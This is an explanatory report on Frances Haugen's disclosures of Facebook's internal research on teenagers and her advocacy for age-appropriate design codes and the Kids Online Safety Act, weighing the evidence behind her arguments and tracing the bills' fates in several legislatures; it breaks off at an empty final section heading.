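# Frances Haugen's Advocacy for Children's Online Safety Laws

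## What did Frances Haugen disclose, and what would the laws she supports require?

Frances Haugen is an American product manager who in 2021 disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents from Facebook, the owner of Instagram, which renamed itself Meta that October. She has since argued for two kinds of law that require online platforms to design their products safely for children. An age-appropriate design code requires services that children are likely to use to build in privacy and safety by default. The United Kingdom adopted such a code in 2020, and California followed in 2022. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a US federal bill that senators first introduced in 2022, would put platforms under a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to minors from their design.

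In *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), her written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Haugen said she had worked as a product manager since 2006, at Google, Pinterest, Yelp and Facebook. She worked mostly on algorithmic products, such as search on Google+ and recommendation systems like the one behind Facebook's News Feed. Such systems commonly use engagement-based ranking, which chooses what users see by predicting what will keep them viewing, clicking or commenting. She joined Facebook in 2019 as lead product manager for civic misinformation and later worked on counter-espionage. Other people did the research on teenagers that she copied and disclosed. In 2021 she passed documents to the Wall Street Journal, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what listed companies tell investors.

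### The research on teenagers and Instagram

The documents covered many subjects besides Instagram, including political discourse and human trafficking (The Wall Street Journal, 2021). In the debate on children's safety, the figure repeated most is 32%. This is the share of teenage girls who already felt bad about their bodies for whom Instagram made body image worse, but it has been repeated as if it applied to all teenage girls.

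Facebook later released the slides with its own notes, and the annotated version, *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, describes how the survey worked. Researchers had a list of 22 "hard life moments", including anxiety, loneliness and dissatisfaction with one's body. Each respondent got six of these at random and said whether they had experienced each one in the past 30 days, on Instagram or off it. Those who said yes to at least one then answered a follow-up question about how Instagram had affected a single problem. They chose from five answers ranging from "made it a lot better" to "made it a lot worse", which the researchers later merged into better, worse and no impact.

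*The Facebook Files on Instagram Harms*, a blog page that reproduces the leaked slides, gives 22,410 survey respondents in six countries, aged from 13 to over 65. The survey routed few of them to the questions about body image and Instagram, and by Facebook's count, fewer than 150 teenage girls across the six countries answered those questions. *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021) reports that 22% of these girls said Instagram made them feel better about the problem and 45.5% said it made no difference. That leaves 32.5%, or fewer than fifty girls, who felt worse. Even if all the girls who answered had been a simple random sample, the margin of error would be at least seven points either way, and the gap between "worse" and "better" would fall short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. They were not a random sample, and the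 researchers did not adjust for who chose to respond.

This kind of survey records what people believe caused a problem. A girl who felt bad about her body last month cannot know how she would have felt without Instagram, and the survey had no comparison group that could show the difference. She may blame the app for a feeling that began at school, or overlook an effect the app did have. To measure the effect, researchers would need something like an experiment that randomly assigns some teenagers to stay off Instagram and compares them with the rest. The answers do show that a substantial minority of the girls who had this problem and responded to the survey thought Instagram made it worse. Facebook's staff had that result in 2019.

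The other widely quoted findings have similar limits. The statement that teenagers blame Instagram for rising anxiety and depression came from focus groups with 40 teenage users in the US and UK who were already struggling with body image, self-esteem, low mood or similar problems. In a survey of 1,296 American and 1,309 British teenagers, 13% of the British users and 6% of the American users who reported suicidal thoughts traced them to Instagram. Meta's figure of about 1%, or some 26 people, can also be right, because it divides the same answers by the total number of teenagers surveyed.

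Meta replied that the Journal had misrepresented its research. Raychoudhury, then the company's head of research, pointed out that on 11 of the 12 problems on the slide in question, more of the affected girls answered "better" than "worse". The split was 51% to 13% for loneliness and 57% to 9% for sadness. Raychoudhury said the slides used shorthand headlines because they were for colleagues who understood the limits of the work, and focused on bad results because the aim was to find things to fix.

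Meta is correct about the denominator, which many later retellings have got wrong. Its complaint against the Journal is weaker, because the headline "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls" was Facebook's own, and the Journal's sentence, as Raychoudhury quotes it, describes the research as being about girls "who experience the issues". Meta's reassuring numbers come from the same survey, with the same routing and self-reporting. If the method cannot show that Instagram harms girls' body image, it cannot show that Instagram relieves their loneliness either. Facebook attached much the same warning to a second deck, from October 2019, saying that the results were subjective perceptions and that the method could not test causal claims.

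### Age-appropriate design codes

The UK code came first. The Information Commissioner's Office, the country's data protection regulator, drew it up under the Data Protection Act 2018. It came into force on 2 September 2020, and services had until 2 September 2021 to conform. It contains fifteen standards and treats everyone under 18 as a child.

The UK code applies to services that children are "likely to access", meaning that access is more probable than not, judging by the service's content, its appeal and the provider's measures to keep them out. The older American law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, protects the data of under-13s and applies to services aimed at them or to operators that actually know a user is that young. A general-audience social network could stay outside that law by setting a minimum age of 13 and not checking closely whether users were younger.

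A service covered by the code must first carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks that its use of data creates for children, and must treat the child's best interests as a primary consideration. It must set privacy to high by default, collect only the data it needs, and keep location tracking and profiling off unless it has a compelling reason not to. It may not nudge children into weakening those settings or use their data in ways that harm their well-being. It must also either establish users' ages with a degree of certainty appropriate to the risk or give every user the protections meant for children. Methods of estimating or establishing age, including inference from behavioural signals, are called age assurance. Age verification is a stricter form that requires proof, such as an identity document.

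The regulator takes the code into account when deciding whether a company has broken data protection law, but breaking the code is not an offence in itself. Fines for breaking that law can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

AB 2273, the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022, put most of this into an American statute. It also protects under-18s and uses the test "likely to be accessed by children", but it lists indicators: evidence that a significant number of children routinely use the service, advertising aimed at children, design elements that appeal to them, such as cartoons or games, or the company's own audience research. It applies to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds of revenue or data trading. Before launching a new service or feature, these businesses must assess whether its design could harm children, including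 by exposing them to harmful content or contacts, and write a timed plan to reduce the risks they find. If the state attorney general requests an assessment, the business must provide it within five business days. The act's high-privacy defaults and limits on profiling, location tracking and manipulative interfaces follow the British model.

Only the attorney general can enforce the California act. Penalties are up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one, but a business in substantial compliance first gets 90 days to fix the problem. A federal judge blocked the act before it took effect by issuing a preliminary injunction, which bars enforcement while a challenge is decided. Other states still passed their own codes, Maryland in 2024 and Nebraska and Vermont in 2025.

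The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 is a separate law with its own regulator, Ofcom. It deals mainly with illegal content and content harmful to children, such as pornography or material that promotes suicide or eating disorders. Services must assess and reduce the risk that children will see this content. The design codes focus on children's data, while KOSA focuses on product features.

### The Kids Online Safety Act

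Cooley's *Comprehensive Online Safety Legislation Comes to the US* (2026), a law firm's briefing, ranks KOSA as the most significant attempt to remake federal law on children's safety online since the 1998 privacy act. The details of the Senate version have changed over the years. The U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025), introduced in May 2025, shows how the bill's parts fit together.

KOSA would cover online platforms built around user-generated content, online video games, messaging applications and video streaming services, if minors use them or are reasonably likely to. It defines a minor as anyone under 17, so it would not cover 17-year-olds, whom the British and Californian codes protect. Its many exceptions include email, broadband providers, non-profit organisations, schools, libraries and many news and sports sites.

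The duty of care requires a platform to exercise reasonable care "in the creation and implementation of any design feature" so as to prevent and mitigate listed harms. Two conditions narrow it. A reasonable and prudent person would have to agree that the platform could have foreseen the harm, and also that the design feature contributed to it. "Design feature" means anything that will encourage or increase the time minors spend on the platform or how often they use it; the bill's examples include infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications, rewards for time spent and appearance-altering filters. The harms are:

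- eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behaviours
- depressive and anxiety disorders, where the symptoms are clinically diagnosable and related to compulsive usage
- patterns of use that indicate compulsive usage
- physical violence, or online harassment severe enough to affect a major life activity
- sexual exploitation and abuse
- the distribution, sale or use of narcotic drugs, tobacco, cannabis, gambling or alcohol
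- financial harm from unfair or deceptive practices

The bill also specifies that platforms need not stop a minor from deliberately searching for content, and it bars government bodies from enforcing the duty based on users' viewpoints. Much of the civil-liberties dispute is about whether those clauses are enough.

Besides the duty, platforms have more concrete obligations when they "know" that a user is a minor. A platform also counts as knowing when objective circumstances fairly imply it, so a company cannot simply ignore the signs. The platform must give these users tools to limit who can contact them, restrict the sharing of their location, and opt out of personalised recommendations in favour of a chronological feed. Each of these must default to the platform's most protective setting. Parents must get tools to view a minor's settings, restrict purchases and limit time on the platform,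 and for children under 13 they must also be able to change the settings. Platforms that consist mainly of user-generated content and have more than 10 million monthly US users must also publish a yearly report based on an independent audit.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would enforce all of this title as it enforces its rules against unfair or deceptive practices. State attorneys general could sue over the safeguards, the disclosures and the audits, but under the 2025 text they could not sue over the duty of care.

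### The House alternative

On 29 June 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act (KIDS Act), a package that contains a different bill also called KOSA. Its text, in the Congressional Record (2026), requires platforms to "establish, implement, maintain, and enforce reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" that address four harms, but states that this does not impose a duty of care. The Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), a briefing by the research arm of Congress, compares the House text with the Senate bill as amended in committee on 5 August 2026.

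| | Senate KOSA, as amended | House KOSA, in the KIDS Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main obligation | Reasonable care in creating and implementing design features | Reasonable policies, practices and procedures, suited to the platform's size and complexity |
| Harms on both lists | Severe threats of violence; sexual exploitation; drugs, tobacco, gambling and alcohol; financial harm from deceptive practices | The same |
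| Harms on one list only | Eating disorders, substance use disorders, suicidal behaviours, certain depressive and anxiety disorders, compulsive usage | None |
| Services | Includes video games, messaging and video streaming | Platforms whose primary purpose is sharing user-generated content |
| When a platform "knows" a user's age | Actual knowledge, or knowledge that circumstances fairly imply | Knew or should have known |
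| Direct messages | No explicit requirements | Controls for teenagers and alerts for parents |

The House text is stronger in some respects. Its messaging controls go further, and its yearly audit has no 10-million-user threshold. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), "should have known" probably covers a company that failed to learn what a reasonably diligent one would have learned. State attorneys general could enforce the whole text after notifying the FTC. But it leaves out the harms that the Instagram research was about. An industry source told Roll Call for *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) that companies are more used to working under the House's "reasonable" standard, while the duty of care is less tested.

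Both bills specify that operators do not have to verify users' ages. The Congressional Research Service expects that some might do so anyway to make sure they comply.

### One feature under each law

Suppose a 14-year-old uses a video app that automatically plays one clip after another. At 12:30 a.m., the app sends a notification about a new clip.

How the UK code applies to an app depends largely on how the app uses a child's data. Under the code, services should avoid autoplay that uses personal data to prolong a session without an active choice by the child. A notification timed from the child's viewing habits raises the same problem, and the provider would have to address it in its impact assessment. The regulator would have less basis to act against an identical alert sent to every subscriber at once, because it would use almost no data about the child.

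California's act names autoplay and notifications among the features that an assessment must examine. A business that finds a risk would need a plan to mitigate or eliminate it before children get access. The act does not require businesses to turn autoplay off, but it forbids them from using a child's personal information in a way they know, or have reason to know, is materially detrimental to the child's health or well-being.

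The Senate's KOSA would regulate the feature in two ways. Once the company knows the user is 14, it must limit autoplay and notifications by default. The bill's duty of care also applies to the feature's design. The bill defines compulsive usage as persistent, repetitive use that significantly affects a major life activity, such as sleeping. If a reasonable person would foresee that midnight alerts contribute to such use, the company must take reasonable care in how it builds and sends them. Holding the alerts until morning might satisfy that duty, though the bill doesn't specify an hour.

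The House text has a similar default, but it covers a narrower set of features, those that encourage compulsive usage. It also defines compulsive usage more strictly, requiring that the use substantially limit a major life activity. The bills differ more if the company has supplied the setting and the 14-year-old turns the alerts back on. The House's section on harms would then require nothing more, because lost sleep and compulsive use are not among the four harms that a platform's policies must address. Under the Senate bill, the FTC could still ask whether the company had taken reasonable care in designing the alerts.

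## Why does Haugen think children need such laws, and how well do her arguments hold up?

Haugen's case is mostly about incentives. She thinks companies such as Meta already know how to make their products safer for children but hold back because safer products earn slightly less. She made this argument most concisely in February 2024, when she urged a Vermont Senate committee to back an age-appropriate design code (Haugen, 2024, *Testimony of Frances Haugen*).

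### Advertising and the feed

In her account, Facebook around 2010 worked like an email inbox, where people read posts from those they had chosen to hear from. But friends and family don't post enough to fill several hours a day, and a company that sells advertising earns more the longer each user stays. So Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and TikTok came to fill their feeds with material that an algorithm picks from an endless supply. Haugen says engagement-based ranking often favours more extreme content because such content keeps children online longer. Her example is a child who looks up healthy eating and exercise and is soon getting posts about disordered eating.

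She had given more detail in London in October 2021, in the hearing transcribed in UK Parliament's *Consideration of government's draft Online Safety Bill* (2021). She said Facebook was unwilling to make resharing harder because sessions 1% shorter would mean 1% less revenue. She also described two groups of staff with conflicting aims. One had found that the number of times a day people open Facebook indicates their risk of "problematic use", the company's term for use that people cannot control and that harms their health, schooling or work. The other wanted to increase that number because it predicts who will still be a user in three months. She added that she had seen no document in which Facebook set out to make addiction worse, so her charge is neglect, which needs less proof than intent.

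Few people would dispute that advertising rewards time on the app, but the extra time isn't necessarily harmful. In a survey of 1,480 Americans aged 13 to 17, Bickham, Hunt and colleagues (2022), in *Adolescent Media Use*, found that 73% thought using screens to communicate with friends helped their well-being, and half thought the same of browsing social media. But the U.S. Surgeon General's *Social Media and Youth Mental Health* (2023) cites a model that attributes 31% of social media use to self-control problems, which habit makes worse. If that estimate is roughly right, people want most of the time they spend on these apps but would rather not spend almost a third of it, and the company earns advertising money from both.

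Her example about eating is a factual claim about what the algorithms do, and she told the British committee that Facebook's own research contained such cases. A 2026 test of TikTok offers some outside evidence. Researchers led by the computer scientist Laura Edelson set up a teenager's account and searched for eating-disorder content, which TikTok is supposed to keep from minors. Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* reports that the app then suggested further searches, including "how to pretend to eat your food" and "razor blade skin".

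That is a serious failure, but it differs from Haugen's example. The suggestions appeared in search, not in the feed, and the Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing* makes clear that the account had already been used to look for eating-disorder content. To test whether an interest in healthy eating leads to such content, researchers would need many accounts that start with recipes and exercise, a comparison group that starts with something unrelated, and a count of what appears in each feed over several weeks.

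### Sleep

Haugen ranks lost sleep among the most serious dangers of social media for children. She told the Vermont committee that, according to the Surgeon General, 30% of adolescents were on screens until midnight on most school nights. She added, "If 30% are until midnight, probably 10 or 15% are until 2:00 AM."

The first figure has a real source, though the wording has changed. The Surgeon General wrote that nearly one in three adolescents report using screen media until midnight or later on a typical weekday, citing a survey by Bickham and colleagues. The researchers asked teenagers what time they usually stopped using media for the night, including television and video games as well as phones. They ran the survey between late April and mid-June 2022, with participants from online panels that reward people for answering. They set quotas for age, gender and ethnicity but did not use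 a random sample.

The figure for 2 a.m. is Haugen's own extrapolation. She did something similar in London, where she told the committee that although Facebook's surveys put problematic use at between 5.8% and 8% of 14-year-olds, the real number was "probably 15% or 20%", because many would not admit it to themselves. Under-reporting is plausible, but she had no data to show how much to adjust either figure. Lawmakers who repeat these numbers may well mistake them for research findings.

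Measurements of actual phone use have since become available. In a study reported by Contemporary Pediatrics (2026), adolescents used a smartphone for an average of 50 minutes on school nights, with more than 65% of that time on social media apps. Just over half of them, 342 teenagers, used the phone between midnight and 4 a.m. at least once during the study, and their mean overnight use was 23.7 minutes. KTVU's *Teens spend nearly an hour on phones in late-night hours before school* notes that, judging by the spread of the results, many of the teenagers hardly used their phones at all. Because the study counted teenagers who used the phone overnight at least once, rather than on most school nights, these figures neither confirm nor refute the 30%. They do show that social media takes up most of the time teenagers spend on their phones at night, which a question about all screens could not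 show.

Haugen says the evidence is "extremely, extremely clear" that lost sleep hurts children at school and raises their risk of depression, bipolar disorder, schizophrenia, drug use and accidents. The Surgeon General's advisory supports part of this. It links poor sleep to depressive symptoms and suicidal thoughts, and cites a review of 42 studies that consistently found worse and shorter sleep among young people who used social media heavily. Its passage on sleep does not mention bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. Most of the research is also correlational, so part of the link may come from teenagers who pick up their phones because they can't sleep for some other reason.

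Even so, her argument about sleep seems the strongest of her arguments about harm. The mechanism is simple and easy to believe, since teenagers can't sleep while they are scrolling at 1 a.m. In the 2022 survey, 63.3% of teenagers said that screens interfered with their sleep. And even if the effect is small, children would lose very little from a rule that silences notifications overnight.

### Product safety and parents' choices

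Haugen wants someone other than parents to have a duty to make an app safe, even after a parent has agreed to it. Parents already rely on such a duty for car seats, which they do not test themselves. In London she compared social media with medicines, saying that a drug company has to show that its product is safe, whereas the public has had to prove that Facebook is dangerous.

The comparison with medicines goes further than the laws she supports, because the British and Californian codes and KOSA don't require a regulator to approve an app before its release. Car seats are a closer match, but a laboratory can crash a car seat and measure the force on a dummy. Nobody has an equivalent test for a feed, which shows every child something different.

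Her argument about the burden of proof does not depend on either comparison being exact. The Surgeon General concluded that there was not enough evidence to call social media sufficiently safe for children, and treated that as a reason to act, whereas someone who thinks the public must first prove harm would wait. Who is right depends partly on how much harm the precaution itself would do. Making a 14-year-old's account private by default would do little, but a rule that cut teenagers off from friends or from information they need would do much more, and would call for better evidence.

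Haugen expects companies to reply that parents should decide, with the app store asking for their permission before a child installs anything. She supports more tools for parents, but objects that permission to install an app does nothing to make the app safe.

There is also reason to doubt that parents can do the job alone. In the survey by Bickham and colleagues, 31.8% of teenagers said their family had no rules about screens, and only 12.4% had a limit on total time. About half of those with rules, or roughly a third of the whole sample, said their parents enforced them often or always.

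Many children tell Haugen that they want to spend more time with their friends in person. A family that sets limits can't make this happen alone, she argues, because the friends have to choose it too. She told the British committee that teenagers in Facebook's research felt unable to control their use of Instagram and feared being ostracised if they left. The survey answers are consistent with that. Two-thirds of the teenagers surveyed messaged friends through social media every day, yet 46.6% preferred seeing people in person and another 40% liked both equally.

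A rule that covers every child can help here. If nobody in a class gets alerts at midnight, a child who is asleep misses little. But this argument supports shared limits, whereas the codes and KOSA consist largely of settings that each user can change. A girl who switches to a chronological feed still has friends who have not. The argument may therefore favour fixed night-time limits, or even a minimum age, over better design. Haugen herself said in 2021 that she was "deeply worried" it might not be possible to make Instagram safe for a 14-year-old, which is in some tension with her campaign for design rules.

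Meta now makes a similar argument about companies. In August 2026 it settled with 52 attorneys general who accused it of harming young users. The terms include time limits and restrictions during school hours, according to The Regulatory Review's *Access Bans and Safety by Design*. Meta (2026) said in its announcement that teenagers move between dozens of apps a day, and it called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. Meta has a commercial motive, since rivals without such limits could gain the time teenagers no longer spend on Instagram. But it is right that teenagers move between apps, which is a reason to prefer a law over a settlement with one company.

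### The UK code as proof

Haugen cites Britain as evidence that regulation works. Meta had begun publishing lists of its safety features, and she told the Vermont committee that if one ranked these by their effect on children, "the vast majority" would date from a couple of weeks in summer 2021, though she supplied no ranking. She credited the UK code, after which she said Facebook decided to raise its minimum standard worldwide.

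The timing of the platforms' changes fits the code's deadline of 2 September 2021. On 27 July, Instagram announced that new accounts of under-16s, or under-18s in some countries, would be private by default. It also said it would make young people's accounts harder to find for adults who had behaved suspiciously, and let advertisers target under-18s only by age, gender and location. On 10 August, YouTube announced that it would turn autoplay off by default for users aged 13 to 17. Two days later, TikTok said it would stop sending push notifications after 9 p.m. to users aged 13 to 15, and after 10 p.m. to those aged 16 and 17.

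Three companies announced changes in the spirit of the code within about two weeks of one another, shortly before the deadline, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the code was not the only pressure on Facebook. American attorneys general had been urging it since May to abandon its plan for an Instagram for younger children. "The vast majority" is also doubtful. Instagram had announced in March 2021 that it would stop adults from messaging under-18s who did not follow them, arguably a bigger protection than some of the summer's changes. Later in 2024, after Haugen testified, Meta launched Teen Accounts, which apply a set of protections automatically.

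It is hard to tell whether the code made children safer. If Haugen is right that Meta made the changes everywhere, researchers can't compare British children with children in a country where the apps stayed the same. They would have to use the companies' internal records instead, such as how many messages from unknown adults reached teenagers before and after each change.

The 2026 tests, which included the TikTok searches, addressed the narrower question of whether the features work as the companies say. Edelson's team tested 86 features that Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube promote as protecting children. According to MobileSyrup, the team used dummy accounts to simulate three situations: a child using the app normally, a teenager trying to get around a restriction, and an adult with bad intentions trying to reach a teenager. A feature passed if it worked as described and a child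 could realistically find and use it.

Only 35 features passed. The other 51 failed in different ways, as Northeastern University sets out:

- Nine were "missing", meaning that the researchers could not trigger them even by following the company's instructions.
- Thirty-four were "broken". They did not do their job, or a user could easily get around them, in some cases by misspelling a blocked word.
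- Eight were only "buried", too deep in the settings or too hard to configure for an average child.

Not counting the buried tools, 43 of the 86, or half, failed to work. Failure rates were 50% on TikTok, 55% on YouTube, 66% on Instagram and 73% on Snapchat. Adult accounts on Snapchat could find and message teenagers without restriction. Every safeguard against bullying and similar conduct failed on all four platforms. One in three of the tools meant to curb compulsive use worked.

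TikTok replied that its internal review had confirmed that the features worked as intended. YouTube said that 84% of parents who had used its supervised accounts agreed that these gave them confidence in their child's safety, but parents' confidence is no evidence that the tools work. Better reasons for caution are that the count gives a trivial feature the same weight as a vital one, and that deciding what is "easy to get around" takes judgement. Haugen has also worked with two of the five people behind the tests, Edelson and Damon McCoy. Children and Screens' *Do Social Media Child Safety and Content Moderation Features Work?* lists a 2025 paper on feed design that she wrote with them. However, anyone with a few dummy accounts can repeat the tests, so readers need not take the results on trust.

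The results give Haugen's argument mixed support. Even if Meta released its best tools in 2021, two-thirds of Instagram's features were still failing five years later, so the code can hardly have been enough. But Instagram's private default for teenagers, which began for under-16s in summer 2021, passed. TikTok's version for under-13s, who can watch but cannot comment or message, also worked. Edelson concluded that safe defaults work very well, and that for the youngest users it is better to remove a risky service than to add protections around it. This supports the codes' rules on defaults much more than it supports laws that would let a company comply by adding more optional tools.

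### Does social media cause mental illness?

Several large studies have found that teenagers who spend more time on social media have worse mental health, but researchers disagree about how much of the difference is due to social media.

The Surgeon General collected much of the evidence for a causal effect of social media on mental health. One study followed 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15 and adjusted for their initial mental health. Those who spent more than three hours a day on social media faced double the risk of poor outcomes, including symptoms of depression and anxiety. Another study came closer to an experiment because Facebook opened to American colleges at different times. Facebook's arrival was associated with a 9% rise in depression over the baseline and a 12% rise in anxiety. In actual experiments, college-aged people who cut their use to 30 minutes a day for three weeks became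 less depressed, and adults who deactivated an account for four weeks reported greater well-being.

None of the last three studies was about children. Participants in the experiments also knew they had cut back, and may have reported the improvement they expected. The college study is a further problem for Haugen because those students joined an early version of Facebook, built around friends, which she considers better than today's feeds. If it made students depressed, engagement-based ranking cannot have been the reason.

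The Surgeon General's advisory acknowledges that most of the research is correlational and that the relationship may run in both directions. The National Academies' review, which Hopelab's *A Double-Edged Sword* calls a landmark, went further and found that the literature did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. *A Double-Edged Sword* itself emphasizes that platforms, content and young people's existing difficulties differ so much that general conclusions fit few cases.

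More recent data also leave it unclear whether screen time causes the symptoms. *Adolescent social media use and its association with mental health* uses a survey of 8,466 pupils aged 12 to 15 in Bradford, England, in 2023–24. Its model estimates how many fewer pupils would have clinical levels of anxiety or depression symptoms under various daily time limits. But the survey measured screen time and symptoms only once, and the estimates hold only if screen time causes the symptoms. If anxious children are turning to their phones for relief, a limit would achieve less.

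Meanwhile, courts have had to decide cases without waiting for scientific agreement. A Los Angeles jury sided with a young woman who said Meta's and Google's apps had hooked her in childhood and damaged her mental health. The judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Techdirt's opinion piece *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) objects that experts reject the science behind such verdicts. But a civil jury decides what probably happened to one person, so it can be right about this woman even if the average effect on teenagers is close to zero. For the same reason, its verdict is weak evidence about the average effect.

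The states' case against Meta might have tested the evidence more broadly, but it was settled in August, and a settlement does not establish causation. Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial* reports that a federal judge had mostly refused to rule for either side in advance and had sent the dispute towards an advisory jury. AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) estimates that the settlement and a separate agreement with Texas could together cost Meta about $18 billion.

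Haugen's warnings about depression and eating disorders depend directly on whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and so does the case for naming those conditions in KOSA's duty of care. Her argument about incentives depends on it in part, because advertising explains why a company would ignore a harm but doesn't show that the harm exists. Her argument about sleep requires only that late-night use makes children sleep less. Her point about families choosing together requires only that many teenagers would cut back if their friends did. The case for protecting children from predatory adults' messages doesn't depend on whether social media causes mental illness.

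## What did she do with lawmakers, and what became of the bills?

Haugen has testified to lawmakers, written to them and endorsed their bills, but other people wrote the laws she supports. California and Vermont passed design codes that she spoke in favor of, and Britain passed its Online Safety Act. Minnesota's code never got out of committee, and Congress has not yet passed the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA).

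### Congress and the origins of KOSA

On 5 October 2021 Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee on consumer protection, led by the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Marsha Blackburn. In her written statement she mainly asked for transparency, beginning with full access to Facebook's data for researchers the company did not direct. She also called for reform of Section 230, the law that shields platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. The children's media charity Common Sense Media endorsed that call the same day in *Jim Steyer, Founder and CEO of Common Sense, Issues Statement* (2021), but added that reform would not be enough. On 1 December she testified again, to a House subcommittee that was considering changes to Section 230.

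Blumenthal and Blackburn introduced KOSA in February 2022, four months after the Senate hearing. Their account of the bill's origins, in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage of Bipartisan Kids Online Safety Act* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026), mentions the Wall Street Journal's reporting and five subcommittee hearings. It does not name Haugen, but she was the source for the reporting and testified at one of the hearings. CT Mirror, a Connecticut news site, says Haugen's insight into the platforms "spurred" several federal proposals, including KOSA.

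So she helped bring the bill about, but the senators chose what went into it. They built it around a duty of care, whereas she had first called for transparency and changes to Section 230. The bill's audits would provide some of the transparency she wanted.

In October 2022 the campaign group Issue One launched the Council for Responsible Social Media, whose members included Haugen, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two former defence secretaries, Leon Panetta and Chuck Hagel. KOSA was the first bill the council endorsed. In Issue One's *Diverse council of leaders calls on Congress to protect kids' online safety*, Haugen praised the bill's protective defaults and its opt-out from algorithmic recommendations, and said the duty of care mattered most. The council wanted Congress to act in the last weeks of the 2022 session. The Senate Commerce Committee had approved the bill 28–0 in July,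 but the session ended without a vote in the full Senate.

### Britain and the European Union

Three weeks after the Senate hearing, on 25 October 2021, Haugen gave evidence in London to a joint committee of MPs and peers examining the draft Online Safety Bill. She described Facebook's research on problematic use and argued that the company should have to disclose how it detects users under 13. The committee's report that December quoted her evidence and recommended that the bill deal with risks from the design of platforms as well as with individual pieces of content. She gave evidence again on 26 May 2022, to the MPs going through the bill clause by clause.

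Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, and two of its provisions resemble points she had made. One requires a service assessing its risks to children to consider features that affect how much children use it, and the Act gives autoplay as an example. The other requires a service that uses a measure to keep out children below a certain age to explain in its terms of service how the measure works and to apply it consistently.

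The resemblance is weak evidence of Haugen's influence, because British campaigners had pressed for similar rules before she became publicly known. Beeban Kidron, the peer who championed the UK's design code, sat on the joint committee. Haugen contributed evidence from inside Facebook that the campaigners could not supply.

She estimated in the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook whistleblower works to pass new internet laws* that she also spent about five and a half weeks in Europe supporting the EU's Digital Services Act. She testified, met with ministries and civil society groups, and wrote an opinion piece for the New York Times. The law bans online advertising that targets children, though it covers far more than children's safety.

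### California

In early 2022 the White House invited Haugen to the State of the Union address as the first lady's guest. The charity Common Sense Media helped arrange the invitation. Her lawyers had approached the charity some months earlier about working together, and its founder, Jim Steyer, said they had planned to work on federal and Californian legislation and to mobilise young people. The charity was also helping her set up her own nonprofit.

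Common Sense Media then asked her to support AB 2273, California's design code, and she agreed. That spring she held a question-and-answer session in Sacramento for state lawmakers on how algorithms affect people. She told the Los Angeles Times that she had no part in drafting the bill and should not get too much credit for it, but that children deserved the same standards online as they have for physical toys.

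Buffy Wicks, the Assembly member who wrote AB 2273 and had worked at Common Sense Media, gave a similar account. She credited Haugen with raising public awareness, "especially on the issue of kids", and with explaining to lawmakers and advocates why the state needed such policies. The newspaper concluded that the bill had developed independently of Haugen, though her disclosures had raised the stakes.

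California would probably have had a bill like this without her, since it was modeled on the British code, which took effect before her disclosures. It is harder to say whether the bill would have passed without her. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2022, and a federal judge blocked it a year later.

A second Californian bill, the Social Media Platform Duty to Children Act, would have let parents sue companies for designing addictive software. One of its sponsors, the Republican Jordan Cunningham, said Haugen's leaks were a catalyst for it, but he had never worked or spoken with her, and she said she wasn't aware of the bill. It died in the state senate that August.

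### Vermont and Minnesota

In February 2024 Haugen backed design codes in two more states. She testified for Vermont's S.289 on 15 February, and on 21 February she wrote to a Minnesota House committee in support of a similar bill, HF2257. Her letter, *Support HF2257* (2024), closely follows the Vermont testimony, including the order of the objections she expected from technology companies. In both states she asked lawmakers to change the companies' incentives by passing the bill.

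Vermont's legislature put a reduced version of S.289 into a broader privacy bill, H.121, and passed it in May, according to Tech Policy Press' *Vermont Data Privacy Act*. Governor Phil Scott vetoed it on 13 June. Scott (2024) objected in his veto letter that the bill created an "unnecessary and avoidable level of risk", partly because it would let private individuals sue companies, which would make Vermont "a national outlier". He also objected to the children's code because a court had already blocked California's. The House voted 128–17 to override the veto, but the Senate fell short.

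Issue One blames the veto on a state-wide lobbying campaign by technology companies. That may be true, but Governor Scott's stated worry about lawsuits was reasonable in 2024. Supporters reintroduced the code the next year as a separate bill, S.69. Dick Gephardt, a former congressman who co-chairs the council that Haugen belongs to, gave written testimony for it. He had spoken in person for the earlier version. Scott signed S.69 on 12 June 2025.

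The Vermont code takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), a digital rights group that supported it. EPIC reports that the governor signed it to protect children "in a reasonable and responsible way". *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law* (Sugue, 2026) reports that NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, asked a federal court to stop the code in November 2026.

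In Minnesota, the House Commerce Committee approved HF2257 by voice vote on the day of Haugen's letter, according to Communications Daily's *Minnesota Committees Advance Kids' Design Bill in the House* (2024). The letter probably did not decide the vote, since she addressed it to the committee's chair, Zack Stephenson, who was already one of the bill's sponsors, and two committees had approved earlier versions in 2023.

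LegiScan's *MN HF2257* shows that another committee backed the bill on 18 April 2024 and sent it to the committee that handles spending. The same day, a deadline rule diverted it to the rules committee, and it got no further. BillTrack50's *MN HF2257* lists it as dead on 20 May.

### KOSA from 2023 to 2026

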